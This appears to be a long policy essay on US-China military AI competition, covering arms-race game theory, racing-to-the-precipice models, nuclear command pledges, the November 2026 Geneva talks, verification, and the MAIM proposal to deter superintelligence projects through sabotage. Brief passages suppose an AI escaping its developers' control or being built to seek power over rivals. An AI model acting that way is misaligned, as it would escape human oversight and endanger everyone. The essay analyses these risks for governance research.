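Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasted two views of what happens when states arm. On the deterrence view, wars start because an aggressor doubts that its opponents will fight, so those opponents should arm and stand firm. The standard example is Hitler in the 1930s. On the spiral view, wars start because governments that mainly want safety mistake each other's precautions for aggression, so arming makes war more likely. The usual example is the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. The two views call for opposite policies, and a government often cannot tell which kind of rival it faces.

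In an article two years later, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

| | Defensive weapons look different | Defensive and offensive weapons look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Arming for safety alarms nobody | Arming causes some alarm, but each side can afford to wait |
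| Attack has the advantage | Aggressors give themselves away by what they buy | Even peaceful states have reason to arm and to strike early |

Sea mines and short-range drones belong near the top left. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a drone with a range of 50 kilometres launched from Taiwan's main island can hit a landing fleet but not the Chinese mainland. Long-range drones and targeting software belong further to the right, because the same software can find both landing ships and the missile batteries that protect a coast.

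The American Replicator programme shows how easily such a purchase can look threatening. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. American officials presented this as deterrence, but a Chinese planner could reasonably see it as a plan to fight close to China's shores and ask for more drones in response.

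### Two games that look alike

Two simple games show why each side's preferences matter. In both, two governments decide separately whether to race for AI weapons or hold back. The payoffs are invented numbers, and higher is better.

| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| One government races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
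| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 2 instead of 1. Both governments therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. In an arms race with this structure, a government's payoff is 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while its rival races. A government that expects its rival to hold back therefore does better by holding back too. If t is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4t + 1(1 − t) and racing is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), so restraint is better when t is above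 one half.

That threshold depends on how bad it is to hold back while the other side arms. If holding back alone is worth −5 instead of 1, perhaps because the weapons favour a surprise attack, t has to be above seven eighths. Two governments that both prefer restraint could still end up racing because neither trusts the other quite enough.

Karp's claim that rivals "will proceed" whatever the democracies do assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the rival's choice depends on what it expects the United States to do, so announcing that a race is inevitable helps to start one. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans also cited the prisoner's dilemma in February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain. Only 35 of the 85 governments there signed a non-binding declaration, and the United States and China did not.

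Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if the game is repeated and each side would respond to cheating by racing. Suppose each year counts 90 percent as much as the year before. A side that holds back gets 3 a year indefinitely, while a cheater gets 4 a year until the rival notices and 2 a year afterwards. Then cheating is the better choice only if it stays hidden for seven years or more. This assumes that no lead gained in the meantime is decisive. If two years of secret work could win a war, the rival would have to notice much sooner for restraint to last.

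Which game the United States and China are playing probably depends on the weapon. Either government might well gain from being the only one with good targeting software, but it is hard to see what it would gain from being the only one to let a machine launch its nuclear missiles, except perhaps the credibility of an automatic threat.

### Trading safety for speed

A race can also make the weapons less safe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as a competition between several teams to build the first very powerful AI.

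1. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random from a range between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses how much care to take, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
3. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins.
4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is represented in the model by enmity, e. When e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

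Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the next by d. The second team can overtake by taking slightly less care than s − d. That gives it a successful AI with probability s − d, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. It will cut corners if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore take no more care than

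s = d/e

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's level of care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, care rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely careful.

Solving the model for full enmity gives these average chances of disaster:

| Range of skill and what the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
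|---|---|---|
| Skill from 0 to 1, nobody knows any team's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Skill from 0 to 1, everyone knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |
| Skill from 0 to 4, nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 20% |
| Skill from 0 to 4, everyone knows every team's skill | 23% | 45% |

An arms race is usually more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It is less dangerous when skill matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, information about where the teams stand makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much care to give up.

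This gives some support to the case for American superiority, since a team with a long lead can be careful. But a team has to gain that lead first, and close competitors take the greatest risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, including a model by Stafford and colleagues. In that model, too, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and investment in safety can raise the risk because developers who feel safer deploy immature systems earlier.

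The Armstrong model only partly fits military competition. In the model, the winner takes everything, but a country that is second to develop drones can still use them. The model also assumes that taking care only slows a competitor down. In practice, an army that fields unreliable weapons may shoot down its own aircraft, so commanders have selfish reasons to test them. The model fits best when a government believes that whichever side is first to build a particular system will dominate the other permanently.

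### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, checking whether both sides had been arming unusually fast beforehand. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with stricter rules, counting an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years.

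| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the difference comes from the world wars. Wallace counted each pair of enemies separately, so one great war could supply many of his cases. Diehl merged disputes that belonged to the same war. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in Diehl's figures about a quarter of the time. Susan Sample later reworked the data and found a link between arms races and war before 1945, but little sign of one afterwards, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful.

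Cause and effect are harder to separate. Governments arm because they expect war, so hostility could produce both the arms race and the war. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 40 are between bitter enemies and 60 between mild rivals. Half of the bitter disputes and 5 percent of the mild ones end in war, whether or not an arms race comes first. If 30 of the bitter disputes and 6 of the mild ones follow an arms race, about 43 percent of the disputes after a race will end in war, compared with 12 percent of the others. A researcher who could not measure bitterness would conclude that arms races more than triple the risk of war.

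The studies can also understate the deterrent effect of arms races. They look only at cases where a dispute occurred, so they miss any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. The Cold War arms race was the largest in history, and the superpowers never fought each other.

Samuel Huntington suggested in 1958 that arms races for better technology are less likely to end in war than races for greater numbers. In a race for numbers, each round costs more than the last, and one side can calculate when it will fall hopelessly behind. In a technological race, each invention can make the previous ones obsolete and bring the rivals level again. This is mildly reassuring about AI, unless governments come to believe that one invention will settle the competition.

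Arms races seem to be a warning sign of war, and perhaps a moderate cause of it. Wallace's figure of 82 percent is far too high to use as a forecast for the United States and China.

### Is this an arms race at all?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, argued in "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021) that AI competition is not an arms race, a term scholars reserve for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast. Military AI then took up well under 1 percent of the American defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so most of the competition is between companies selling to civilians. He still thought the competition dangerous, because countries might field unsafe systems to avoid falling behind, and because faster weapons could push people out of decisions. Most of the scholars whom Hatz reviews agree that AI competition as a whole is not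 an arms race, though several think there could be one in military applications.

Pentagon requests have since grown from $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 to about $54 billion for autonomous warfare alone in 2027. The categories differ, and the larger figure includes many drones that would need engines and explosives with or without AI. Even so, this is the kind of abnormal growth that Scharre could not find in 2021.

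Data on Chinese spending are much poorer. The official defence budget does not list AI separately, and its growth was fast but steady, at 7.2 percent each year from 2023 to 2025. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated from purchasing records that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI around 2020, about the same as the Pentagon at the time. In *Jacob Stokes Testimony*, Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that China sees AI as central to advancing its military power. China paraded uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones through Beijing in September 2025, although a parade does not show how well they work.

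The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all adding AI tools to nuclear command systems, according to Arms Control Today. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI "integral" to his command's mission of interpreting large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). China also learns from other countries' wars by exchanging battlefield knowledge with Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Kempkey and colleagues.

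An arms race requires each side to react to the other, so spending by one side does not prove that a race exists. Replicator was an explicit reaction to China's advantage in numbers, and China's 2019 white paper cited American competition as a reason to modernise. This looks like the beginning of an arms race in military AI.

### Promises about nuclear launch

If superiority risks an arms race, rivals could instead try to agree on limits. The United States and China have so far agreed on one. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

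China agreed even though an agreement had looked unlikely four months earlier. At that time, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US find common ground* (2024) argued that the idea had never appealed to China as a bargaining point. The United States, Britain and France had already made the promise on their own in 2022, so China would gain nothing new from Washington in return for making it too. China's agreement is what one would expect in a stag hunt, where a government keeps its promise because breaking it would bring no advantage.

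The Lima promise, like the earlier ones, does not cover the software that raises the alarm or lists the president's options. Daryl Kimball, who wrote the Arms Control Today editorial, calls the principle necessary but insufficient because governments have not agreed on definitions or held sustained talks about how each would apply it. He proposes adding a binding agreement, an end to plans for prompt retaliation, and a declaration that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Giving up prompt retaliation would strengthen premise 5 the most, because leaders with hours to decide have less use for a machine that decides in seconds. Leaders would also have to trust that their missiles would survive a first strike.

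The timing is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for a binding deal.

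At a five-day review conference that began on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a protocol or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said existing law covered the weapons.

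Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last days:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" stood in the draft as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define.
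4. At about two on Saturday morning, it was an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the most important change. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that he told AFP some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 on a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

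Thöni called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Two years is a long time for weapons whose software changes every few months, and Russia and the United States will still have a veto when the two years are over.

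Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty has probably saved many civilians, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would do little to restrain a race between them.

China's position shows how much the effect of a ban depends on its definitions. In a 2018 paper, China described the weapons it was worried about as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what their makers expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would leave China free to build almost everything else. The Geneva agenda is wider but still leaves out software that proposes targets, and Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy criticises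 it in Gulf News as "very narrow".

### The Rome declaration and unofficial talks

On 16 July 2026, some 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic leaders signed the Rome Declaration (Catholic Culture, *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*). It says, "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*). The signatories fear that combining AI with nuclear weapons is rapidly eroding human control (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

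The Nobel laureates who signed thus sided with von Suttner, who trusted peace congresses to end war, rather than with Nobel, who trusted weapons. None of the signatories commands an arsenal, but scientists' appeals have mattered before, mostly when they gave governments something specific to negotiate. In the late 1950s, for example, American and Soviet experts worked out together how seismographs could detect nuclear tests, and the first test ban followed in 1963.

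The nearest equivalent for military AI is a series of unofficial meetings that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since October 2019, according to CISAC's *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*. One result is a pair of glossaries, one by American experts (in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*) and one by Chinese experts, so that each side knows what the other means. Shared understanding of terms matters because the Chinese word for deterrence, for example, includes compellence. Sisson's American contribution to *Steps Toward AI Governance* argues that the two leading AI powers have a special responsibility to protect civilians from military AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) again presents both an American and a Chinese view of possible steps.

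The United States and China have some common ground to build on. CNAS notes that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting too fast for people to control. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that a global convention was unrealistic for now. He suggested that the two countries discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, agreed that the two countries should lead. A moratorium would appeal most to governments that fear what lies beyond the threshold more than they fear a rival crossing it first, and it would need a way to verify compliance.

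### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could verify the nuclear treaties of the Cold War because missiles are physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, so inspectors used a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can distinguish banned AI from permitted AI in this way. Researchers are trying to predict what a program will do from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

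Random inspection would help if inspectors could recognise a violation. Suppose a country has 1,000 drones and has put forbidden software on 5 percent of them. Inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one violation. But the owner could install the forbidden software the day after they left. Removing a drone's need for human approval might take an afternoon, which would give a rival far less warning than a battleship that takes years to build.

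Inspection also gives away secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that it exposes a country to attack, and that often no level of openness meets both conditions. This is hard with software, because an inspector who could read a targeting program well enough to confirm that it waits for approval could probably also learn how to fool it. In the Armstrong model, rivals who learn exactly how close the race is may also take less care.

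CNAS (2023) thinks a complete ban on military AI is unlikely because the technology is so widely available, but that governments could regulate or prohibit certain uses. Some uses are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

| Possible limit | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Software inside the command system |
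| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Tests, bases and the design of large vehicles | Warheads loaded in secret |
| A cap on large drone ships and aircraft | The number of hulls and airframes | How much each can do by itself |
| No uncrewed weapons in an agreed strip of sea | Drones on the surface or in the air | Small underwater drones |
| A person approves each attack | Records, if the owner shares them afterwards | A software update that removes the requirement |

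The promise in the first row needs little checking as long as neither side would gain by breaking it. Russia has already made the second row difficult by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The third resembles the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which ended a battleship race by fixing ratios of 5 to 5 to 3 for Britain, the United States and Japan. It worked for more than a decade, though the navies moved much of their competition to cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. A cap on large drones might likewise shift spending to small ones.

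Where inspection fails, rivals can still make accidents less likely. Michael Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, modelled on a 1972 pact in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to harass each other's ships. Each side could also mark its autonomous vehicles so that a captain who meets one knows it is autonomous. Fujimoto and Benz think such confidence-building measures may be the most that governments can manage for now, since they have hardly decided what they want from military AI. These measures are well suited to preventing inadvertent escalation, because both sides want to avoid it, but they would not stop a government that meant to get ahead.

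The history of nuclear control suggests when stricter limits become possible. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. According to Hatz, who draws on Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. A government that announces that it seeks dominance in military AI is in the position of the United States in 1946. China is likely to see, with some reason, any limit that government proposes as a way to stay ahead.

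## Threatening to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI

A country that cannot get its rival to agree to a limit on AI could try to impose one by sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They expect great powers to use sabotage to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that if every government expects its rivals to wreck such a project, none will attempt it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

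### A threat against building the weapon

Nobel expected governments to acquire terrible weapons and then be too afraid to fight. Under MAIM, they would be too afraid to acquire the weapon, and a rival would carry out the threat in peacetime. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A company or government hands AI research over to a large number of AI systems that work without people. Hendrycks calls this an intelligence recursion.
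2. Each generation of AI builds a better one, so a small lead grows quickly.
3. The leader uses its AI to invent weapons that nobody else can match, or loses control of the AI, which would endanger everyone.
4. Rivals foresee both outcomes and disable the project before it gets that far.

They could start with spying and secret interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

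Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to deterrence by denial than to terror, because the target would lose an AI project rather than its cities. It is also partly compellence, because the leading companies are already trying to automate their research and a rival would be threatening sabotage to make them stop.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and find that MAIM lacks most of what makes a nuclear threat work.

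| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | Research that a rival considers too advanced |
| What the rival can see | Explosions on its territory | Buildings, chips and whatever its spies find |
| Chance of success | Very high if the missiles survive | Unknown |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its project, perhaps only for months |

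Training a larger AI model is ordinary business, so it is a less clear trigger for sabotage than a nuclear attack is for retaliation. Warnings of a nuclear attack can be false, as in 1983, but nobody could mistake the destruction of a city for routine activity.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM should not have to meet the standards of nuclear retaliation. A saboteur acts first, so it does not need weapons that can survive an attack, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible. These points answer two objections, but a saboteur still has to decide when to act.

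### When sabotage would be worth the risk

Suppose a government thinks that a rival's project, left alone, has a chance m of ending in a monopoly or a loss of control, which would cost the government L. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s, but would start a war costing W with probability w. Sabotage is worthwhile when smL > wW, or

m > wW/(sL)

The table uses invented numbers, with W set at 500. In one column the government considers domination much less bad than war, and in the other it considers them equally bad.

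| Method | s | w | m must exceed, if L is 100 | m must exceed, if L is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack | 0.3 | 0.01 | 17% | 3% |
| Open cyberattack on the power supply | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% | 10% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 0.8 | 0.3 | Never worthwhile | 38% |

Violent sabotage works better, but a government needs to be much more certain about the rival's project before using it. The threat is credible only if the government fears domination by the rival about as much as war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China's leaders do, and think these leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

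### Seeing how far a project has come

To estimate m, a government has to know what its rival is building. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat, but a satellite photograph does not show what the chips inside are computing. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread the work over many sites or put it underground.

Spies can supply some of the missing information. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney agrees that China could probably follow technical progress inside American projects, but thinks it would find the consequences much harder to predict. Influential people in China also tend to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could misjudge even good information.

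Mistakes in the other direction would be more dangerous. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND warn that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes inspections to improve that information.

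Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how inspectors might check AI chips. Each chip would carry a small processor that could prove what work the chip had done. It might carry two, one built by each rival, so that neither had to trust the other's. Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them, but with 100 devices the chance falls to about 10 percent. The system is better suited to detecting a large project than to preventing theft, because secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, whereas smuggling out a finished model might take only one.

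### Agreeing on what crosses the line

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence needs a clearly communicated line that rivals must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, when a huge number of AIs design the next generation on their own.

But companies approach this point gradually, so a developer could automate a little more each month without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. This tactic is known as salami slicing. The developer could also keep a few people formally in charge, just as an army can keep an officer who approves every target on a list.

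Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an unclear line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. A state could also use minor sabotage to warn a rival that its project had gone too far.

The comparison with infrastructure is only partly convincing. Governments don't shut down other countries' power grids as part of their normal work, so they can easily stay well away from the line. AI companies, however, improve their models every day and could cross an unclear line without meaning to.

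### Disabling the project

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think there are easier ways to sabotage a rival. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take money and time that a developer wants to spend on research. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, and the United States might then be afraid to use its own AI for military purposes.

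Sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. *Against racing to AGI* points out that researchers would also keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power. Eventually they could surpass today's best models without large data centres, which would leave a saboteur few obvious targets.

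Even sabotage that works might not deter. Rehman and colleagues object that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to the leader, losing the project to sabotage costs it 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability q. If giving up is worth nothing, the leader does better by racing unless

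100(1 − q) − 10q < 0

which requires q to be above 91 percent. But if the leader may continue with slower, supervised AI research worth 60, it should stop racing once q passes 36 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar reply without the numbers, saying that MAIM can push a determined rival towards less risky methods. This works only with assurance: the rival must believe that nobody will sabotage its slower project too.

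### Sabotage without a war

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear strategy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that even a cyberattack on an American AI project would carry a nuclear risk for China. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this ambiguous threat as evidence that unclear lines can deter, but the same threat would also protect American data centres from the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

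Supporters argue that China would start with a small act of sabotage and escalate in steps, giving both governments time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. Delaney suggests building data centres far from military bases and cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The milder steps on the escalation ladder may stop working, however. *Against racing to AGI* describes a future in which AI systems repair the flaws in a laboratory's software and guard it so well that spies and hackers fail. The only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and a government might order one because it mistakenly believed that a particular data centre was training a dangerous model. Hendrycks and Khoja want states not to protect their projects that heavily, but each state has other reasons to do so, including preventing ordinary theft.

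They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which escalated to bombing in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and by 2026 the two countries were at war. The precedent shows that governments will attack a programme they fear, but it gives little reason to think that attacking a nuclear power's programme would be safe.

Delaney estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China's sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are personal judgments, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result to 51 percent.

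### Shifting power and preventive attack

A government might attack a rival's AI project even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Like the German generals of 1914, it might prefer to fight before its rival grows too strong. The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size.

Suppose a country disputes a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year. The country values each year's yield at 95 percent of the previous year's, so owning the territory permanently is worth 20. War would do 5 units of damage to the country. It has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so the expected value of fighting now is 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 7.

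If the country's chance of winning will drop to 50 percent next year, fighting will then be worth only 5, and its rival will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival handed over the whole territory for the first year, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75, so the country does better to attack now. If its chance instead drops by two percentage points a year, waiting is worth 7.27 and it has no reason to attack. After five such years its chance has also fallen to 50 percent, but war was not the better choice in any of them.

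This is why Mazarr reaches a very different conclusion from Hendrycks and Khoja. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, reaching some fields long before others, so no single moment would justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to produce one large jump.

Nuclear weapons change the calculation too. If war would do 200 units of harm instead of 5, attacking is far worse than losing the territory altogether. A preventive attack on a nuclear power makes sense only if the attacker thinks the fighting will stay limited, or that being at its rival's mercy would be about as bad as a nuclear war.

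*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines such pressures. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios and puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than when it wants to prevent a rival's. If so, the leader could be more dangerous than the country behind it. One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may be able to attack more easily, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

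According to the newsletter Import AI, the study also finds that the risk depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Leaders who take AI seriously may handle it more carefully but also have more reason to attack, which puts their advisers in an awkward position. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which for now makes preventive war less likely. They find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They also worry that a race for AI would give both sides another reason to fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

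The leader could try to reassure its rivals. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI models' rules that they must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a model without that rule. But China would have to trust that nobody could remove the rule, and American leaders may not want to bind themselves so tightly.

### Would a decisive lead end deterrence?

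All of this assumes that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. LawAI, a research institute, agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that this could happen only if AI overcame nuclear deterrence. It adds that countries would then take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, endangering everyone, whoever won the race.

A country would need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of AI progress, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can stay close by stealing models or by training their own on a leader's outputs. The leader would also have to turn its inventions into large numbers of weapons, which takes factories and time. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. Governments can disconnect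 their launch systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave the attacker's cities exposed to retaliation.

In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. A defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* replied in the comments on their article that a short lag can become a large gap if progress speeds up. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lag amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. That is a good reason to take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously.

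### How much time automation leaves

Abecassis argues that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years. A simple limit helps to compare these views. If AI does a share a of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research speeds up by at most

1/(1 − a)

Suppose a decisive lead takes five years of progress at the ordinary pace, and a rival needs five months to notice, decide and act.

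| Share of research AI does | Greatest speed-up | Time to a decisive lead | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 44 months | 39 months |
| 80% | 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 6 months | 1 month |
| 98% | 50 times | 5 weeks | None |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so a rival could see steady automation for a long time with little sign of danger. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI does not do the work it leads instantly, so the real speed-up may be smaller than the table allows. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October no significant speed-up in its own progress, although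 AI wrote most of its production code. Waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips could slow even a fully automated laboratory.

Still, a share that can grow from 1 to 26 percent in six months could pass through the dangerous range before two governments had agreed where that range begins. If rivals drew the line earlier, for example at 50 percent, they would be less sure that the project would lead to a monopoly, so m would be lower and only the mildest sabotage would be worth the risk. Faster automation therefore leaves less time between when a serious threat becomes credible and when it comes too late.

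### Sabotage, racing and the alternatives

*Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence by sabotage is safer than a race. Either could escalate to nuclear war. Sabotage could buy time to make AI safe, but it could also encourage governments to build AI that seeks power over their rivals, and such AI might be harder to control.

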